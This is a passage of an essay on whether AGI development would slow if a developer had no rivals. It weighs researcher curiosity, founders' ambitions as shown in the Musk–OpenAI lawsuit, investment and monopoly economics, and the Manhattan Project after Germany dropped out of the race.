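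If Hinton and Aguirre are right, curiosity helps to explain why talented people do the work, but owners decide how many of them to hire and how much compute they get. A developer with no rival would still attract curious researchers. It would have less need to let them follow their interests, because they could not leave to do the same work at another company, as they can now.

### Evidence from scientists in other fields

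Economists have tried to measure how much scientists care about science for its own sake. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern (2004) studied the job offers that biologists received as they finished their postdoctoral research. He compared offers made to the same person, because the firms that give scientists the most freedom may also hire the best scientists, who command higher pay. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer less money, which suggests that scientists were willing to give up some pay for that freedom.

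Curiosity is only one possible reason the biologists accepted lower pay. Publishing a result brings its discoverer credit and may help them get their next job, but it doesn't improve their understanding of the result. Some of the biologists may therefore have taken less money to build a reputation. Stern's comparison also concerns which jobs people take, not how fast they work, and someone could take a pay cut to work on a slow problem without a manager hurrying them.

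In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen studied the effort and output of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in firms. A survey asked how important various features of a job were to them, including salary, intellectual challenge, independence and job security. Sauermann and Cohen compared the answers with the hours people worked and the number of patent applications they had contributed to.

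People who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to produce more patents, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to produce fewer. Longer hours also went with more patents but explained little of the connection between motives and output. The curious scientists seem to have produced more per hour, perhaps because they chose better problems or thought harder about them.

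This is some evidence that curious people work faster, but it is a correlation, and success may also make people enjoy a challenge more. The result for money suggests that curiosity works alongside pay and does not replace it. Neither study looked at scientists in firms without competitors, so we can't tell from them how much of the effort would have continued without competition.

### When curiosity does not make AGI come sooner

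Even a very curious researcher may not want to build the largest possible model. Developers make models more capable partly by using more compute in training, and Aguirre notes that "scaling laws" connect the amount of compute to the resulting capability. A company can therefore have a strong commercial reason to train a much larger version of last year's model, although its researchers might find a new method more interesting. Some would still be curious about what the larger model could do.

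Building a working model may not show them how intelligence works, either. Aguirre compares a neural network to a brain because looking at its billions of numbers reveals little about what it is thinking. A company that built AGI would learn that machines can match people, but might not learn how. Someone with Hinton's original question might therefore prefer to spend years studying an existing model.

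Curiosity can also lead researchers to a different kind of AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals in the world. They argue that it could form hypotheses and help design experiments without the independence that makes AI agents dangerous. A researcher who wants to understand nature might find this as interesting as AGI. The Scientist AI is still a research plan, and pursuing it would not necessarily slow development. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate with more compute, and hope it could eventually help researchers build superintelligence more safely.

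Curiosity can also be patient. Charles Darwin had worked out the main idea of natural selection by the end of the 1830s, but he did not publish it for about twenty years, and spent eight of those years largely studying barnacles. He began writing a long book on the theory in 1856. In June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same idea. Within weeks, Darwin's friends arranged for papers by both men to be read together, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared in November 1859. Darwin would probably have published without Wallace's essay, but later.

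Wallace threatened Darwin's *priority*, the credit that goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Wanting priority is a positional motive, and scientists can feel it strongly while also being curious. In the 1980s, Hinton and Terry Sejnowski developed a learning method called the Boltzmann machine, which they found so elegant that they were convinced it must be how the brain works. They also thought it might win them a Nobel Prize, and agreed to split the money if only one of them got it. Hinton was still interested in the brain for its own sake, but such mixed motives make it hard to say how much of any scientist's haste comes from wanting to know and how much from wanting to be the one who makes the discovery.

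With no rival developer, researchers in the same company could still race each other to make a discovery first. Two teams might both hurry to solve a problem if only one would get the credit. The company could encourage this by letting researchers publish under their own names, or reduce it by keeping results secret and crediting everyone. With secrecy and shared credit, researchers might be just as curious but in less of a hurry.

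## Personal ambition: power, credit, wealth and a longer life

Besides credit, whoever runs the company that builds AGI might gain power over an important technology, a fortune and perhaps a much longer life. Some of these ambitions would no longer be urgent if no other developer could ever enter the field.

A person who wants to control AGI has to hurry while others are trying to build it, because a rival might get there first. Without rivals, he would control it whenever it arrived, though he might still hurry if he expected to die or lose his job before then. Someone who wants a place in history is in a similar position, since the only developer in the world would get the credit whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2045, provided he was still in charge.

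A founder can become a billionaire from products that fall well short of AGI, because investors pay for what they expect a company to earn. A founder who wants the money soon has a reason to hurry even without a rival, although that reason probably weakens as he gets richer.

A developer who wants AGI to help him live longer has a reason to hurry even with no competitor, because he would get nothing from a cure for ageing that came after his death.

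A developer's wish to be first ends when no rivals remain. A wish to beat a particular person can end sooner, because that person may give up while a dozen other companies carry on. But a developer who mainly wanted to beat someone in California would not slow down if every Chinese laboratory closed.

### The 2017 quarrel over control

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails and notes in which its founders wrote unusually frankly about ambition. Musk founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. He gave it $38 million in its first years, and later accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. The founders wrote the documents for each other or for themselves, so they are better evidence of their motives than speeches, but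 each side has published the extracts that suit it.

In the earliest email, from May 2015, Altman made a competitive argument to Musk. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world and whose staff would be paid as if they worked at a startup. Musk was a possible backer, so Altman may have chosen the argument he thought would persuade him.

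By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for compute and should set up a for-profit company to raise the money. Sutskever wrote that with enough funding, they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others from the negotiations that followed.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50–60% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, he would have 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge,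 although he said he hated the job. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying.

The founders' concern about control may have slowed them down. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that working with him gave them the best chance of success, and that they would give up their own shares and control to do so, but they would not accept his terms. In early 2018, they also turned down his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla. By OpenAI's account, the merger would have given them a billion-dollar budget immediately, which would have been a good reason to accept if they had cared only about speed.

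It is hard to tell whether a person wants power or fears someone else having it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote by email that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared it too. They also thought Musk's own terms could make him a dictator. At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". A developer who only feared Hassabis could relax if Hassabis left the field, but one who wanted control would still want it. The emails don't show which motive a founder had, because Google was competing with OpenAI the whole time.

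When Musk urged the others to hurry, he usually seemed to have a rival in mind. In February 2016, he called for "a high sense of urgency" in an email about DeepMind's growing chance of success. In January 2018, he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. In the same September email, they wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied to the thread that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, but he did not answer their questions.

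OpenAI also claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Brockman repeated the claim about Mars in court, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. Both claims come from Musk's opponents. If they are true, some of his ambitions did not depend on beating a competitor. Wanting to build the city in his lifetime would have given him a reason to make money quickly, though expecting his children to inherit control of AGI would have given him less reason to hurry.

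### Brockman's notes

Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained, shows that he wanted both money and independence. In the late summer of 2017, while considering OpenAI's future structure, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same passage, he called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, according to Tom's Hardware. He also thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026).

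Brockman testified in May 2026 that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He said his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and he conceded that he had not. He defended the arrangement by saying that the non-profit's stake in the company was worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world, according to Local News Matters.

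These notes are about getting rich rather than getting AGI sooner. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." He has since exceeded his billion-dollar target about thirtyfold and still works at OpenAI, so he probably has other reasons for staying, though he may simply want more money now than he did then.

The November notes also show Brockman's ambition to outdo Musk. Musk had told him that nobody would give OpenAI the $10 billion it wanted, and boasted that he could raise huge sums for Tesla in a week. Brockman wrote that success would show Musk that "we can outperform him", even in a field where Musk excelled. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces this entry to show that Musk had quoted the journal selectively, but leaves out the entry about the billion dollars. The rivalry was over fundraising, so it would have made AGI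 come sooner only if more money sped up development. Brockman also had moral doubts, writing that turning the non-profit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Even in private, Brockman had at least three motives, and the court did not rank them. In January, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the case to trial after finding that the notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk about keeping the non-profit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The jury never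 reached the question of whether the founders had unjustly enriched themselves, and a finding on it would have addressed what they promised and took, not why they were in a hurry.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, testified at the trial as an expert for Musk that AGI's economic value creates enormous incentives to be first, because a handful of companies could end up controlling most of the world's economic activity. Under cross-examination, he agreed that Musk would have the same incentives if Tesla was developing AGI. If Russell is right, removing rivals would make getting rich from AGI much less urgent, because the only company left would win the market however slowly it moved.

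### What observers infer

Journalists have to infer the founders' motives from interviews, colleagues' accounts and the founders' conduct. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Kevin Roose's portraits of them in his book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) and in interviews.

The portrait of Amodei is mainly about fear. He used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the atomic bomb, and his hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped to launch the American bomb project for fear of Germany, and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei concludes that Amodei believes he must get there "before the reckless do", but is unsure whether the reckless are China or Altman. If Amodei is mainly afraid of Altman, he would hurry just as much without China.

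VandeHei portrays Altman as a brilliant salesman with an unshakable belief in scaling, whose purpose "is the mystery". This portrait doesn't show what he would do without rivals. Hassabis expected scientists to develop AI in a laboratory and show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems, and VandeHei describes him as "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want". He sounds like he would slow down most if the others stopped. But VandeHei also thinks he is trying to recapture his "magic and glory", which would be another reason to sprint.

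VandeHei summarizes another writer's judgments and quotes no reply from any of the three. A label like "the scientist" also oversimplifies a person.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao puts more weight on ideology. She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which justified taking land and labour by claiming a civilising mission, and she describes the belief in AGI at OpenAI as close to religious. Someone who believes in AGI this strongly might want it soon even if nobody else was building it. But some of the believers Hao describes want to go faster and others are frightened of what they are building, so the belief does not determine how fast they want to go.

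Believing oneself fit to control AGI is part ambition and part fear. According to Aguirre, each participant in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power AGI would bring. Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, takes a similar view of OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes a former Anthropic researcher who explained the dynamic as "Hubris. Fear that the next guy will do it even worse." Without a rival, the fear would disappear and the hubris would no longer be a reason to hurry. The hubris might still make a developer unwilling to hand AGI over to anyone else, or to accept a government's order to stop.

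Häggström makes the stronger claim that Amodei is highly motivated to press ahead, "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives". His main evidence is the last paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he thinks shows that Amodei sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. The paragraph is grand, but Amodei is writing about what "we" can do and praises humanity's "strength and wisdom", not his own. Häggström may be right about Amodei's character, but this is weak evidence for it, because many people who do not want glory write grand endings.

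If Häggström is right, it still matters what kind of glory Amodei wants. He could become known for ending a disease with no rival and at his own pace, but beating Altman to AGI would require a race.

### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, after spending millions of dollars and using about 10,000 AI agents. The problem had gone unsolved for generations. According to Murgia, a mathematician in New York and his collaborator from Anthropic had been close to a solution, and a new argument broke out between the two companies over who deserved the credit.

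The quarrel was about who solved the equations first, which would not matter to someone who only wanted to understand them. But people can want credit for a result without having hurried to get it. Murgia does not report that OpenAI spent more or started sooner because the other pair was close. If OpenAI had known nothing about the pair, they would not have affected its speed, but the argument would have been just as bitter.

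This ambition might survive even if all other AI developers were shut out, because the lone developer would still be competing with mathematicians, who have been trying to solve famous problems for centuries without AI. It could hurry to solve one before they did, although this would be a reason to use AI quickly rather than to build AGI.

Murgia thinks the wider rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is "deeply personal". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies filed to go public a week apart. In February, when other leaders joined hands for a photograph with the Indian prime minister, Altman and Amodei refused to hold each other's hands and raised their fists instead.

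### The selfish gamble

A developer who wants AGI to prolong his own life can apply Bostrom's waiting rule using his own yearly chance of dying instead of the average person's.

Selfishness alone does not make him reckless. If AGI kills everyone, it kills him too, so he faces the same risk as everybody else. In this model, he differs from society as a whole because he ignores future people and because he may be older than average. (A rich developer may also be surer than most people of getting the treatment.)

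The table assumes that the catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, and that a successful launch gives a person 1,400 more years. The last row is for a society that counts future people equally with those alive today and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction from other causes.

| Who decides | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
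| Someone with 60 years left | 13% | 12.7 years |
| Someone with 40 years left | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Someone with 25 years left | 27% | 5.8 years |
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
| A society that counts future people | 0.9% | 38 years |

The person with 40 years left would accept about twenty times as much risk as this society would. But he would still wait more than nine years if he had no rival, so wanting a longer life is not always a reason to rush.

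The table probably exaggerates how soon middle-aged developers should launch. It assumes the chance of dying is the same every year, which gives a 50-year-old man with about 28 years left a 3.5% chance of dying in the next year. His actual chance is only about 0.5%. If it doubles every eight years, which is roughly how human mortality rises, he should wait about 13 years from a 50% risk instead of seven. A 75-year-old on the same path should wait a little over three years instead of seven months.

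A rival raises the risk a developer will accept far more than age does. Suppose a developer with 40 years left cares only about being the person who controls AGI, so that losing to a rival is as bad for him as dying. With no rival, he would launch at a risk of about 19%. With the same ambition and a one-in-four chance each year of losing to a rival, he would launch at about 75%, because the chance of losing adds to his chance of dying.

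This is only arithmetic. None of the emails or notes from the lawsuit mentions living longer, so we cannot tell from them whether any developer is making this gamble.

### How ambition can slow people down

A developer who wants to be remembered well has a reason to be careful. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, introduced leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. He won major awards for chemistry, but people now remember him mostly for the harm. Suppose the lone developer who would launch at 19% dreads blame for a disaster as much as he wants credit for a success. He would then launch at about 10% and wait over six years longer.

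Fear of a bad reputation may not deter a developer who expects the blame to come late. Thomas Midgley, who helped develop CFCs, died in 1944, decades before scientists discovered that the gases were damaging the ozone layer. This fear is also a weaker deterrent against extinction than against disasters with survivors, because extinction would leave nobody to blame the developer.

Caution can also help an ambitious person get what he wants. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He may well have meant it, but he wrote it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", in an email about how OpenAI could grow from about 40 people in early 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

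## Money, computing power and staff for a developer with no rival

Brockman's plan to grow OpenAI to 900 people depended on finding someone to pay them. A founder who wants AGI can build it quickly only if investors or customers put up the money, suppliers provide the compute and researchers agree to do the work. Without a rival, any of these groups might be less willing.

Enthusiasm for the mission has not yet raised much money for compute. Musk's donations fell so far short of what OpenAI needed that by 2017 its founders wanted a company that could pay investors back.

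Investors have a reason to hurry even without a race, because waiting costs them money. Investors who put in $100 billion and want a return of 10% a year need $161 billion back if AGI takes five years and $259 billion if it takes ten.

Investors can't always make founders hurry. Under Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust will choose most of the directors. Investors can still refuse to put in more money, though that threat would take time to work. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. But it has committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie's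 *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Its cash and investments would cover less than a third of that, so most of the money has to come from customers or new investors.

### Why companies say they are spending so much

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

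The companies do not publish how much of this spending is meant to beat competitors rather than serve customers, but their executives' explanations give a rough idea. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion in October, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

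Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to other businesses, and together they account for about four-fifths of the planned spending. Microsoft's cloud sales grew 48% in a year, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. If we take the executives at their word, expected demand justifies most of that spending.

This probably overstates the role of ordinary demand, because some of the customers are racing each other. If Anthropic rents more chips to stay ahead of OpenAI, the chips' owner can truthfully report strong demand. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. Without OpenAI, Anthropic might rent fewer chips, and the cloud companies would then have less reason to build.

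Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has given a partly competitive reason for building quickly. In 2025, just after Meta committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028, he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. He said that if superintelligence were possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would be "out of position" on the most important technology (Fortune, 2025).

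Part of his argument would hold even if Meta had no rivals. If superintelligence would earn Meta $300 billion a year, finishing its data centres two years late would cost it $600 billion of income, much more than the couple of hundred billion it might waste by building too early. If superintelligence would earn only $50 billion a year, the same delay would cost $100 billion, and Meta should wait. With rivals, Meta could also lose future customers by being late, so it would hurry in either case.

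Shareholders currently worry both that AI developers are overspending and that they will fall behind by spending too little, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results, but kept its spending plans for 2026 and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. On the same day, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that its new model put the company back among the leaders. Without rivals to keep up with, the shareholders who worry about overspending would have a stronger case.

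Anthropic's prospectus contains both kinds of justification. It effectively suggests a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did in 2025. That is a claim about demand. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

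More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A lone developer could keep selling an old model to customers with no alternative, so some of the pressure to replace models quickly comes from rivals. Anthropic also says that each new model has increased its sales, perhaps because customers can use it for work that the old one could not do, and a lone developer would still have that reason to hurry.

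### More chips, cheaper staff

A developer would find compute much easier to get if its rivals disappeared. Suppose three developers each use a third of the available chips and two of them close. The remaining developer could rent up to three times as many chips as before, probably at a lower price, and nobody else would be using compute to train nearly identical models. For a few years, it could go faster than any of the three did while competing. Cloud companies might then order fewer new chips, because the only large AI developer left could bargain for low prices.

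Contracts would also keep the lone developer working for a while. Anthropic warns that it must pay its $417 billion of commitments whatever happens to its business. A company that has already paid for chips has a strong reason to use them, although it could use them to serve customers or do safety research instead of training a larger model.

Researchers would lose most of their bargaining power if only one developer were hiring. Meta recruited staff for its superintelligence laboratory with offers worth millions of dollars because other companies wanted the same people. A lone developer could pay much less and use the savings to hire more researchers, but lower pay might draw fewer talented people into the field.

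A lone developer would probably have the resources to go faster than today's companies, at least at first. It is harder to say whether doing so would be profitable.

### The economics of a lone innovator

A company with no competitors still wants the profit from a new product. Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why it may want that profit less than a newcomer would. When a monopolist launches something better, its customers stop buying the old product, so part of the new income only replaces income it already had. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

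Suppose a lone developer makes $30 billion a year from AI assistants. AGI would earn it $100 billion a year, but nobody would want the assistants any more. By spending an extra $80 billion on chips and staff, the developer could have AGI a year sooner. A newcomer with no products would gain $100 billion from that year, so it would spend the $80 billion. The lone developer would gain only $70 billion, so it would not spend the money and would get AGI a year later.

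The answer changes if somebody else could enter the market. Suppose a newcomer is ready to launch AGI that year if the lone developer does not, and price competition would then leave the lone developer with only $10 billion. Launching first would be worth $90 billion to the lone developer, so it would spend more to finish sooner. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about monopolists who patent inventions to keep others out.

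| Who is deciding | Profit that year with AGI | Profit that year without it | Most it would pay to have AGI a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer with no products | $100bn | $0 | $100bn |
| A lone developer that nobody can challenge | $100bn | $30bn | $70bn |
| A lone developer with a newcomer ready to launch | $100bn | $10bn | $90bn |

The replacement effect is therefore strongest when a government or some other barrier keeps all competitors out. If current rivals leave but new ones can enter, the effect may almost disappear.

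Its size also depends on what the developer already sells. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If AGI brought in just 1% of the $40 trillion in the prospectus, that would be $400 billion a year, and losing all of Anthropic's present sales would offset about a sixth of the gain. At 10%, the loss would offset less than 2%. Nobody knows what share a developer could capture, and these figures are sales, not profits. Because the market for AGI barely exists yet, a company that sells only AI has little to lose by replacing its current products.

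A lone developer would gain less from AGI as its existing products improved. If it were already earning $2 trillion a year from systems just short of AGI, and AGI would raise this to $2.5 trillion, it would gain only a fifth of what a newcomer would. The attraction that Oppenheimer described grows as a project nears success, but the replacement effect would make the last step less profitable.

Google has a much larger existing business that AI could replace. Its search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, about half of Alphabet's revenue, but its growth has slowed from 19% to 12% since the start of the year. Google added AI to its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, and the feature's popularity has made search less profitable, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Without other companies'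 chatbots, Google could have kept the AI in its laboratories for longer. Google might therefore develop AGI more slowly as the only developer than Anthropic would.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large companies with market power could be better at innovation than small competing ones. A monopolist can keep the gains from a new product, because nobody copies it and undercuts the price. It also has the profits to pay for expensive research.

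AI developers are finding it hard to keep the gains from new models. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI at the same level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Some of that fall comes from cheaper computing, which would help a monopolist too. But a developer without competitors could keep much of the saving and would have more to gain from each new model, which could make it willing to pay for research that would otherwise be too expensive.

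A monopolist's ability to fund research from its own profits probably matters less here, because investors have been willing to fund AI developers before they make a profit. Schumpeter also thought that the threat of new products pushed even monopolists to improve before any competitor appeared. A developer with a permanent, exclusive licence would get a monopolist's high prices without that threat.

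Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile these arguments in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes.

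They explain this by how close the companies are in technology. Competition speeds up companies with equally good technology because one that pulls ahead can make much more money, and fiercer competition makes escaping it more valuable. It discourages a company that is far behind, which gains little by catching up if competition would then wipe out its profit.

Today's leading AI developers are usually only a few months apart, so they look like the companies that competition speeds up. If the explanation holds for them, removing their rivals would take away much of their reason to hurry. But the British data do not include a company without rivals that was trying to invent something that would create most of its own market. Aamir Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, also found a different pattern among American manufacturers, where more competition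 went with slightly less innovation.

The profit motive would give a lone developer good reason to build AGI and, early on, when it had few sales to lose, perhaps to build it quickly. The developer would have much less financial reason to spend whatever it took to finish a month sooner. Anthropic warns investors that its safety precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Without competitors, the same precautions might still delay its income, but it would not lose customers to another company.

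### Companies with no product

Some investors already fund AI research that may not earn anything for years. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", new research companies that researchers founded over two years and that raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

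The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. According to its website, it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It raised $1 billion within four months, and its total funding has reportedly reached $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which does have a product, a service for customising AI models.

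These companies show that investors will fund a founder's goal when the founder has a strong enough reputation. They are weaker evidence about a world without a race, because they are part of one. An investor in Safe Superintelligence may hope that it will overtake OpenAI, or that a larger company will buy it to get its researchers, but nobody would be bidding for Sutskever's team if nobody else were building AGI. Nvidia also gains when more developers need chips.

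Investors might still fund a lone developer, and more confidently than they fund the 29 neolabs, most of which will probably not build AGI first. A lone developer would have no one to beat, and investors might accept slow progress if the developer were almost certain to own the whole market in the end. But they would have less reason to rush. Today, someone who hesitates over Safe Superintelligence may find that others have bought the shares or that OpenAI has built AGI first. A lone developer's investors could wait for a better price, or for proof that the research was working.

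The amounts also differ greatly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend $23 billion about every ten days. The neolabs are good evidence that people will fund an idea without a product, but not that anyone would pay for data centres on today's scale without customers or competitors.

A government might fund AGI instead, whether or not it expected a profit. But if it wanted to beat another country, the funding could dwindle once the other country stopped trying, much as NASA's budget shrank after its peak during the Apollo programme.

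### Why one developer may become several

A developer with no rivals today may create them, because its own staff are the people most able to compete with it. Altman's first argument to Musk for what became OpenAI was that somebody other than Google should develop AI first. According to Murgia, some OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic because they believed that AI needed a more responsible steward. Sutskever had worried about both Musk and Altman during the 2017 dispute over control. He took part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

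In each case, a capable developer already existed, and founders who only wanted AGI to exist might have left the work to it. These founders also cared about who built AGI and how, so the existing developer gave them a reason to start another.

Zuckerberg makes a similar case for Meta. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in an August 2026 essay that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so their success would give big organisations more power at the expense of ordinary people. The argument also suits Meta commercially, since it had been struggling to keep up with those laboratories. Even if he is sincere, his mission requires Meta to be ahead, so his motive depends on Meta's rank among its rivals as well as on his belief about what is good for people.

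A lone developer could not prevent this kind of split just by choosing the right speed. Its more cautious researchers might leave to do the work more safely if it hurried, as Anthropic's founders did, and its impatient ones might leave to do it sooner if it went slowly. A cautious company that splits off can also make everyone go faster. Anthropic was founded to be a more responsible developer, and five years later it is one of the two companies people accuse of racing.

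Few of the people who leave are likely to become serious rivals. Sutskever, Murati and Anthropic's founders were already well known to investors, and an ordinary researcher would find it much harder to raise billions or run a company. Compute could also be an obstacle. Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion, about 2% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on chips and servers, and a lone developer might have reserved most of the available chips. But Anthropic began as a small group that left a larger company, and it now has a model at the top of the rankings.

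An owner who expected researchers to leave and start a rival might hurry to finish AGI first, or pay key researchers generously to stay. A company safe from new competitors could avoid both expenses. If one developer had the only licence to build AGI, its staff could still resign, but they would have to take their disagreement to the government or the newspapers instead of to investors.

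## Cases in which the rival was absent or disappeared

Nobody has tried to build AGI in a world with only one developer, so the closest evidence comes from four projects that lost a rival or had none for a time. Two were the American government's projects to build the atomic bomb and land people on the Moon. The other two were Google's and OpenAI's work on language models before the present race began. To compare them, we need to know who the rival was, when people learned that it had gone or fallen behind, what happened to the speed of the work, and what else might explain that speed.

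### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

Makhijani (1995) writes in *“Always” the target?* that the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined the project for one overriding reason, to have the bomb before Hitler did. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found that the German programme had made almost no progress. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the Los Alamos laboratory tested the first bomb on 16 July.

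Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had already begun to doubt that there was a race. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay about leaving the project, he explains that if the Americans were taking so long, his fear that the Germans would be first was groundless. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalls hearing in October 1944 from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised that anyone knew so early. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

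In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) calls Joseph Rotblat the only physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing the bomb. According to the documentary *Day After Trinity*, scientists at Los Alamos started working six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist there and the brother of the laboratory's director, recalls in the film that when Germany surrendered, "nobody slowed up one little bit."

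The longer hours may have had little to do with Germany, because parts for the bomb were arriving and the test was close, and people work late before a deadline whether or not they have a rival. The size of the workforce is also a poor guide to Germany's influence. It peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944, according to Vincent Jones's official history *Manhattan* (1985), and about two-thirds were construction workers. Their numbers fell as they finished the factories, months before Alsos reported.

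Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, which Robert Oppenheimer later described as the pull of something "technically sweet". Others wanted to end the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these the scientists with a social conscience, and thought that most of the others were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

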